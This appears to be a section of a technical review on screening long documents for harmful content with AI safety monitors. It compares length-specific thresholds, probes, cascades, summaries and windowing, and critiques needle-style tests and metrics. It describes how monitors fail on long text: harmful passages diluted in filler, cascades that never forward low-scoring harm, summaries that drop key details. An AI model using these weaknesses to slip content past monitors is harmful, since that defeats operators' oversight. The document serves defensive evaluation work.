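If the threshold is the *k*-th highest score among *n* benign documents, each later benign document has a *k*/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding it, provided that later documents resemble the sample and no scores tie. With 999 documents and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The true false-positive rate depends on the sample drawn, and has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99 documents, the threshold is the highest score, and the true rate can reach 3%.

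Setting a new threshold for a length band changes how many documents the monitor flags, but not how it ranks them. It cannot help if harmful documents of that length do not score higher than benign ones. Monitors that compare a document with stored examples can also use examples of similar length.

Ronchetti added a second set of 100 examples, each longer than 512 tokens, to kNNGuard's usual short ones. The software uses the short set for prompts of up to 256 tokens and the long set for all others. This raised the hidden-state method's AUROC on long harmful-content prompts from 0.554 to 0.722. Results on short prompts did not change, and choosing between the sets added no running time.

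A single mixed set of the same size, with 25 short and 25 long examples per class, raised AUROC on long prompts only to 0.672. When Ronchetti combined hidden states with the text encoder, the mixed set also lowered AUROC on short prompts, from 0.810 to 0.791 with the Qwen model and from 0.746 to 0.700 with Gemma. The method scales all activations by the average and spread of the stored examples, and when the set mixes two lengths, those values fit neither length well.

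The long examples probably resemble long prompts more closely than the short ones do in subject and format, as well as in length. The long set also raised the AUROC of kNNGuard's text encoder on long prompts from 0.785 to 0.894, even though that encoder truncates its input. The truncated long examples may still be longer than many short ones, so length could account for some of the gain.

Badly chosen length bands can make a monitor worse. On the dataset that tests whether a passage supports an answer, for inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, Ronchetti measured an AUROC of 0.710 with the short examples, 0.853 with the mixed set and 0.649 with separate short and long sets. The software sent all these inputs to the long set, although many were shorter than anything in it. The two sets also came from different collections of questions. An operator therefore needs examples from the whole range of each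 band, or benign documents from that range to set a threshold.

### Training on long inputs

Training a monitor on long inputs addresses the mismatch directly. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training of their attention probe, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, but its false positive rate on long benign prompts rose from 0.0% to 1.17%.

The long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers wrote their own loading system, which made the chips about five times as productive, and had to train in smaller batches. The long prompts do not change the cost of running the finished probe.

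The increase may be manageable for a single probe because probes are small, but it matters more to a team that trains hundreds or thousands of them, as this one did.

The team got nearly the same result without long training by changing the aggregation rule to rolling means. The weighted average error across all their tests was 2.38% for the long-trained probe, 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.53% for the best design from the automated search. For a probe, a suitable aggregation rule seems to take fewer resources than long training.

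Neither approach solved problems unrelated to length. The long-trained probe still missed 29% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns and 36% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

There is less evidence about guardrail language models. AprielGuard did well on long items after training on long sequences, but there was no comparison on the same test, so it is unclear how much that training contributed.

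### Cascades

A cascade reduces the cost of a strong monitor by using it only where a cheap one is unsure. The cheap monitor gives each document a score *s*, and the operator sets two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

| Score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| *s* ≤ τ₁ | Benign |
| τ₁ < *s* < τ₂ | Whatever the stronger monitor decides |
| *s* ≥ τ₂ | Harmful |

The average cost per document is *c*₁ + *f*·*c*₂, where *c*₁ is the cost of running the cheap monitor on a document, *c*₂ is the cost of running the strong one, and *f* is the share of documents that fall between the thresholds.

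Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that combines the selected probe with a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash alone had a weighted test error of 2.04%, and the cascade had a slightly lower error at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash at the lowest-error setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars of most settings overlap, so it is uncertain whether the cascade is more accurate than Flash, but the saving is much clearer.

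To choose the thresholds, the researchers started from a policy that sends every case to the language model. They then let the probe decide more and more cases, beginning with the lowest and highest scores. At each step, they took cases from whichever end added the least error per call saved. The setting with the lowest error is always a single pair of thresholds. A policy that switches at random between pairs can hit an exact budget, but a user could then resubmit a harmful request until it passed.

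The stronger monitor never sees a harmful document that scores below τ₁. If it catches a share *R*₂ of the harmful documents it receives, then

recall = (share of harmful documents at or above τ₂) + (share between the thresholds) × *R*₂

Suppose 70 of 100 harmful documents score above τ₂, 20 fall between the thresholds and 10 score below τ₁. If the stronger monitor catches 90% of the 20 it receives, the cascade finds 88 of the 100. If it catches all 20, the cascade finds 90. The cascade misses the other ten in both cases because documents that score below τ₁ are never sent to the stronger monitor.

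This limit is most serious in long documents. When the first stage takes the mean, dilution makes a harmful document look clearly benign rather than uncertain. A language model placed behind the simplest Gemini probe, which missed 99% of long attacks, would probably have received few of those attacks. When the first stage takes the maximum, long benign documents tend to score higher than short ones, so more of them fall between the thresholds, and long documents take the most compute to read. A cascade for mixed lengths therefore needs both thresholds set separately for each length band.

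The stronger monitor also has to perform well on long text. Flash and the selected probe each missed 8.58% of short attacks, but Flash missed 6.06% of long attacks, twice as many as the probe. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55.41% of long attacks. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%, and cascades with Flash were better than cascades with Pro at every cost.

The routing procedure of Chen and colleagues is a cascade that stops after the first reading only if the result is "unsafe". It checks every "safe" result with a second reading, so the first reading alone cannot cause a harmful document to be missed. But nearly all benign traffic then needs the second reading, and the first reading's false alarms remain.

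### Summaries and asynchronous windows

None of these repairs is meant for harm that appears only when many pieces of text are considered together. Anthropic has used summaries to monitor for such harm since 2024, when it released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single request does not show whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

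In their system, a language model first summarizes each interaction (a prompt and its response) in a few hundred tokens, down from as many as hundreds of thousands. The summary records the user's intent and any real-world effects. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a report that describes the pattern of use, assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions. If the report suggests a violation, staff read the cited interactions and a random sample of others before acting.

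Summaries are text, so they can preserve the relations between interactions that separate scores lose. They can also reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although its instructions did not explicitly cover them.

The published evidence covers the quality of the summaries, not how often the method detects harm. Anthropic staff compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the harm levels but did not publish the results, and they describe the method as early research.

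A summary may omit the passage that matters. If the model condenses 200,000 tokens to 300, a proportional share for a 100-token passage would be less than one token. The passage survives only if the model detects it and selects it as important, which is the task at which guardrails fail in long text. Ratings of ordinary interactions are weak evidence of how well a model does this, because few of those interactions contain a short harmful passage within much harmless text. A summary can also mention the subject without the detail that makes it dangerous. Later stages cannot recover what the first summary omitted unless a reviewer happens to open the original.

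The method is also expensive because a language model has to read every interaction in full, although Sumers and colleagues don't report the cost. The reports lead to warnings and bans, but they arrive after the interaction, too late to stop the response.

Astroware AI cites the risk of losing such details as a reason to avoid summaries. *HaloGuard 1.0* instead proposes asynchronous overlapping windows, any one of which can flag the input. The operator can change the stride without retraining the classifier. According to the report, these windows catch harmful requests whether they come behind long benign filler or are spread across the text.

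The report gives no measurements to support either claim. All its results come from classifying single prompts, and it describes the window monitor only as a design. The claim about filler is plausible, because at least one window should contain most of a short request. The claim about spread-out requests is doubtful, because the classifier classifies each window separately and overlap joins only neighbouring text.

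False alarms also need measuring. If each window had the smaller HaloGuard model's benchmark false positive rate of 4.3%, and errors were independent, the model would flag 57% of benign 10,000-token documents, which have 19 windows each. Ordinary text is probably less provocative than benchmark prompts, so the true figure may be much lower. It could be higher in some languages, because the same model flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages. At that rate, and again with independent errors, it would flag 90% of safe documents that have two windows.

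### Gains and costs compared

The gains in this table come from different tests and use different measures, so they do not rank the repairs.

| Repair | Failure addressed | Measured gain | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, with routing by length | Dilution | F1 from 64.9% to 82.0% | False positives from 16.9% to 29.4%; 1.4 to 2.9 times the tokens | Chen and colleagues |
| Sharpened attention, with routing by length | Dilution | F1 from 64.9% to 76.4% | False positives from 16.9% to 21.9%; 1.5 to 1.8 times the tokens; access to the model's internals | Chen and colleagues |
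| A threshold for each length band | False alarms that rise with length | None measured; keeps false positives near the target if the sample is representative | Checked benign documents of every length; faint passages missed in long documents | Calculation |
| Reference examples for each length | Hidden states that shift with length | AUROC from 0.554 to 0.722 on long prompts | A second set of 100 labelled examples; no extra running time | Ronchetti |
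| Training on long inputs | Attention weights that fail on long prompts | Long attacks missed from 87.9% to 1.3% | 22 times the training cost; false positives on long prompts from 0.0% to 1.2% | Kramár and colleagues |
| Cascade | Expense of a strong monitor | Error slightly below the strong monitor's, with wide error bars | About a fiftieth of the strong monitor's cost; harm below the lower threshold lost | Kramár and colleagues |
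| Summaries of summaries | Harm spread over many interactions | No detection rate published; 96% of summaries accurate enough, 98% complete enough | A language model reads everything; results come after the response | Sumers and colleagues |
| Asynchronous overlapping windows | Truncation; passages cut by a boundary | None reported | About four passes for 10,000 tokens with 4,096-token windows; verdict may come after the response | *HaloGuard 1.0* |

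## Do the tests resemble the documents that monitors meet?

Researchers measured most of these gains on documents they built by inserting a harmful passage into harmless text. This lets them control length and position, but it also affects which monitors do well. Chen and colleagues list their reliance on synthetic documents as a limitation and call for test sets drawn from naturally occurring interactions.

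### What a needle test assumes

In a needle test, the whole document takes the needle's label from the source benchmark, so a document with a harmful needle counts as harmful whatever surrounds it. Flagging a document when any window is harmful is then correct by definition. The needle is also one continuous passage, usually short enough that a small window holds most of it and almost none of the filler.

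Real documents can break these assumptions. Suppose a training manual for content moderators quotes a threat and explains why it violates the rules. The threat alone is harmful, but the manual is not. A guardrail that reads the whole manual could use the explanation to recognize that the manual is harmless, but one that reads 64-word windows may receive only the threat. The needle test has no documents like this, so using context well doesn't raise a guardrail's score. It also has no documents whose parts are harmful only in combination. Such documents would lower the scores of guardrails that read small windows.

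Ghorbanpour and Fraser chose artificial lists of sentences because coherent documents would not have let them vary one factor at a time. They acknowledge that the lists may be easier than real text, since the model does not have to follow harmful content through a narrative.

### Harm that runs through the whole prompt

The long harmful-content prompts in the kNNGuard audit come from Aegis 2.0, a public NVIDIA dataset, and contain no inserted needle. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) describe taking the prompts from existing collections, including human conversations with AI models and "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which tell a model to play a character without rules. Annotators labelled each dialogue as a whole, so the labels do not show where the harm is.

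When Ronchetti scored the first, middle and last 256 tokens separately, the AUROCs were 0.827, 0.834 and 0.808 with Qwen, and 0.853, 0.875 and 0.847 with Gemma. kNNGuard's standard encoder could therefore still score 0.811 with Qwen and 0.758 with Gemma, even though it reads only the first 256 tokens.

The next table compares ways of reading long inputs, averaged over the two language models. All of them use long reference examples.

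| What the monitor reads | AUROC on Aegis 2.0 (harmful content) | AUROC on HaluBench (is the answer supported?) |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder, first 256 tokens only | 0.894 | 0.489 |
| Text encoder, whole input at once | 0.847 | 0.477 |
| Text encoder, windows, mean of top two | 0.853 | 0.467 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.722 | 0.607 |
| Hidden state at every 256th token, mean of top two | 0.828 | 0.562 |

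On Aegis 2.0, the best method ignores everything after the first 256 tokens. It uses a different encoder from the methods in the next two rows, so the comparison is not exact, but truncation clearly did little harm to its performance. On HaluBench, the answer comes at the end of the input, and the only method without pooling that scores clearly above chance uses the hidden state at that position.

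Truncation would do badly on the needle test. If the five needle positions are equally common, a fifth of the needles are at the start of the document. The average guardrail caught 73% of harmful needles in 256-word documents, so a monitor that read only the first 256 words of a 32,768-word document would catch about 15% of harmful needles.

The labelling rules may help explain why harm is so easy to detect anywhere in the Aegis prompts. Ghosh and colleagues also label a prompt unsafe if it is designed to draw out a harmful response, even when its wording would otherwise be acceptable. Long jailbreaks often keep the same role-play throughout, so an encoder may recognise that style from any part. Ronchetti removed test prompts that shared their first 200 characters with a reference example, but this would not remove a copied jailbreak with a rewritten opening.

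Before comparing methods, a tester can score only the first window of each document. If that works about as well as scoring the whole document, the dataset cannot show whether a monitor finds a short passage hidden deep in a long text.

### The text around the needle

Chen and colleagues tested each needle in two kinds of filler, random Wikipedia passages and the passages most similar to the needle in meaning. Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points higher with related filler, depending on length, and the difference was two to three times as large for model responses as for prompts. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the only guardrail that did better with random filler. Tests with random filler therefore slightly overestimate the loss of recall in documents that stay on one subject.

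But the related passages came from the same screened collection, so the comparison leaves out the benign text that is hardest to classify. For example, a harmless article about explosives that caused a false alarm could not serve as filler, even though text like it is likely to surround a harmful passage about explosives.

Subject matter has a larger effect. With the same needles in 32,768-word documents, recall was 49% in source code and 27% in chatbot conversations, probably because a plain-language request stands out more in code than among other chat messages. A team that tested only on code would expect nearly twice the recall it would get on long conversations.

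When the filler was in Chinese, reading in windows raised F1 from 57% to 74%. The needles did not change, and most were presumably in English, so the switch of language could itself have made them stand out. The result is therefore weak evidence about detecting harmful passages written in Chinese.

Results for prompts may not carry over to responses either. In experiments by She and colleagues, adding retrieved passages changed between 3% and 24% of a guardrail's verdicts on prompts. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model was the second most robust of the five guardrails on prompts but the least robust on responses.

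### Million-token prompts made of code

Kramár and colleagues made long benign test prompts by adding code from GitHub to real coding requests. They had Gemini name repositories related to each request, kept those with permissive licences, and placed the code before or after the request. The resulting prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with a maximum of 1,040,000, and the test set included 812 of them.

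They built the long attacks in much the same way, so a probe could not separate the two groups by length or the presence of code alone. They also found that 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks used requests that matched the short training data, and excluded these from the evaluation. If these had stayed in, a probe could have scored well by recognising requests from its training.

The set still leaves out much of what a monitor might receive:

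- The single-message attacks are either under 10,000 tokens or close to the maximum, so the results do not show at what length a probe begins to fail.
- The benign prompts chosen to resemble attacks are all short or multi-turn. There is no matching set of long ones, such as repositories of security-testing tools.
- Each long attack contains a complete harmful request. None has its request split up or hidden inside a source file.
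- All the filler is code, so contracts, medical records and chat logs are untested.

The number of prompts also limits precision. The selected probe's false positive rate of 1.23% is ten prompts out of 812, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.6% to 2.3%. Even a probe that flagged none of the prompts could have a true rate of nearly 0.4%.

### Summary numbers that hide failures

A single score can make a monitor look good when it would fail in use. AUROC measures only ranking, so it can be high even when the threshold no longer fits. The injection detector DeFuse, for example, ranked 2,000-word documents almost perfectly while its default threshold flagged every benign one.

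Kale and Vishwanath show the same problem with activation probes for agents. They compared each attack with a "clean twin", which is the same point in the same task without the injection, and with a look-alike that has the attack's formatting but a harmless message. Standard probes separated attacks from their twins with a median AUROC of 0.87, but at the default threshold they flagged 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

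The researchers then added twins and look-alikes to the training data. The next table compares the two kinds of probe on applications that were not in the training data. Plain-text attacks are the injected requests without their special formatting.

| Measure | Standard probe | Probe trained with twins and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attacks against clean twins | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 70% | 6% |
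| AUROC, plain-text attacks against clean twins | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 95% | 58% |

The AUROCs in the first pair are nearly equal, but the false alarm rates differ more than tenfold. In the second pair, the probe with the higher AUROC catches far fewer attacks because its scores are lower overall in new applications. Ronchetti reports only AUROC for kNNGuard, so readers cannot tell from the gain from 0.554 to 0.828 on long prompts how many harmful prompts an operator would catch or how many harmless ones they would flag.

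F1 depends on the share of harmful cases in the test as well as on the threshold. Ghorbanpour and Fraser had Llama 3 classify comments one at a time, on a dataset where 11% of comments were toxic and on a balanced version of it. In both tests, it caught 98% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 30% of the others, but its F1 was 44% on the original dataset and 86% on the balanced one.

The same arithmetic affects their finding that models do best when about a quarter of a list is harmful. They based it on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences. A classifier with recall fixed at 98% and a false positive rate fixed at 30% would have a macro-F1 of 54% when 5% of sentences are harmful and 75% when 25% are. So part of the measured rise could occur without any change in the model's ability.

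When harmful cases are common, a useless monitor can get a respectable F1. If a share π of the documents is harmful, flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

The next table applies this formula to the five tests of Chen and colleagues. The many-shot and NINJA sets contain only attacks, so their scores are recall. The other scores are F1.

| Test | Harmful share | Flag everything | No repair | Sharpened attention | Windows |
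|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main needle test | 58% | 73.3 | 64.9 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| Many-shot | 100% | 100.0 | 73.6 | 79.8 | 100.0 |
| NINJA | 100% | 100.0 | 65.0 | 75.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3GuardTest, lengthened | 54% | 69.9 | 51.8 | 71.4 | 78.5 |
| ReasoningShieldTest, lengthened | 34% | 50.4 | 53.6 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
| Average | | 78.7 | 61.8 | 74.3 | 83.6 |

On average, a program that flags every document scores higher than sharpened attention and comes within five points of windows. Both repairs still beat that program on all three tests that include safe documents, and they leave most of the safe documents unflagged. But the average doesn't distinguish better detection from more flagging. On the longest needle documents, 64-word windows reached an F1 of 76.1, less than three points above the program that flags everything, while flagging 75% of the safe documents.

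A weighted error can hide a failure on one kind of input. Before settling on their main weighting, Kramár and colleagues used one that gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, false alarms on harmless cybersecurity prompts a weight of 2, and missed attacks a weight of 1. The weights add up to 109 over the nine test sets, so missing every long attack would add less than one percentage point to the weighted error. The paper's totals do not follow exactly from these weights. Under this weighting, the attention probe that missed 92% of long attacks ranked third of 15 monitors, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed 6%.

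### A better evaluation

An evaluation for long documents should vary length, the amount of harmful text, its position and its spread separately. The values below are one workable choice.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Document length | 2,000, 16,000, 128,000 and 900,000 tokens |
| Harmful text | 100 tokens, 5% of the document, 25% of the document |
| Position and spread | One block at the start, in the middle or at the end, or pieces scattered throughout |

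Keeping the harmful text at 100 tokens as the document grows measures the effect of dilution, while keeping its share of the document constant measures the effect of length. In a 2,000-token document, 5% is also 100 tokens, so those two settings coincide and the grid has 44 distinct combinations. Each combination has 100 harmful documents, so its recall is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points either way.

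1. Collect 1,000 benign documents of each length from the kind of traffic the monitor will screen, including difficult ones such as security manuals. In some, insert a harmless passage with the same format and position as a harmful one, so that the insertion itself does not reveal the label.
2. Build the harmful documents from the same kinds of text. Shift each block by a random number of tokens so that window boundaries cut it in different places.
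3. Remove any harmful passage that also appears in the monitor's training data.
4. Choose the window length, stride, aggregation rule and thresholds on separate documents, and fix them before running the test. Kale and Vishwanath set one of their thresholds to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the new application, which requires no examples of attacks.
5. Report recall for every combination and the per-document false positive rate for every length, with the number of documents behind each figure. Count outputs without a readable verdict separately.
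6. Run three simple baselines on the same documents: one that flags everything, one that reads only the first window, and one that knows only the document's length. Where a baseline does nearly as well as the monitor, that part of the test says little about the monitor.

Ten false alarms on 1,000 benign documents of a given length would put the true false-alarm rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The whole test has about 2.3 billion tokens, 86% of them in the longest documents, so a team with a small budget could use fewer of the longest documents and accept wider margins of error.

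The grid still consists of assembled documents, so the test also needs natural ones, in which reviewers label the whole text and mark the harmful passages. Reviewers will sometimes disagree. In Aegis 2.0, where each item had at least three annotations, agreement was about 74%, and annotators could mark ambiguous cases "Needs Caution". A test of long documents needs a similar category so that a monitor's score does not depend on cases that reviewers cannot settle.
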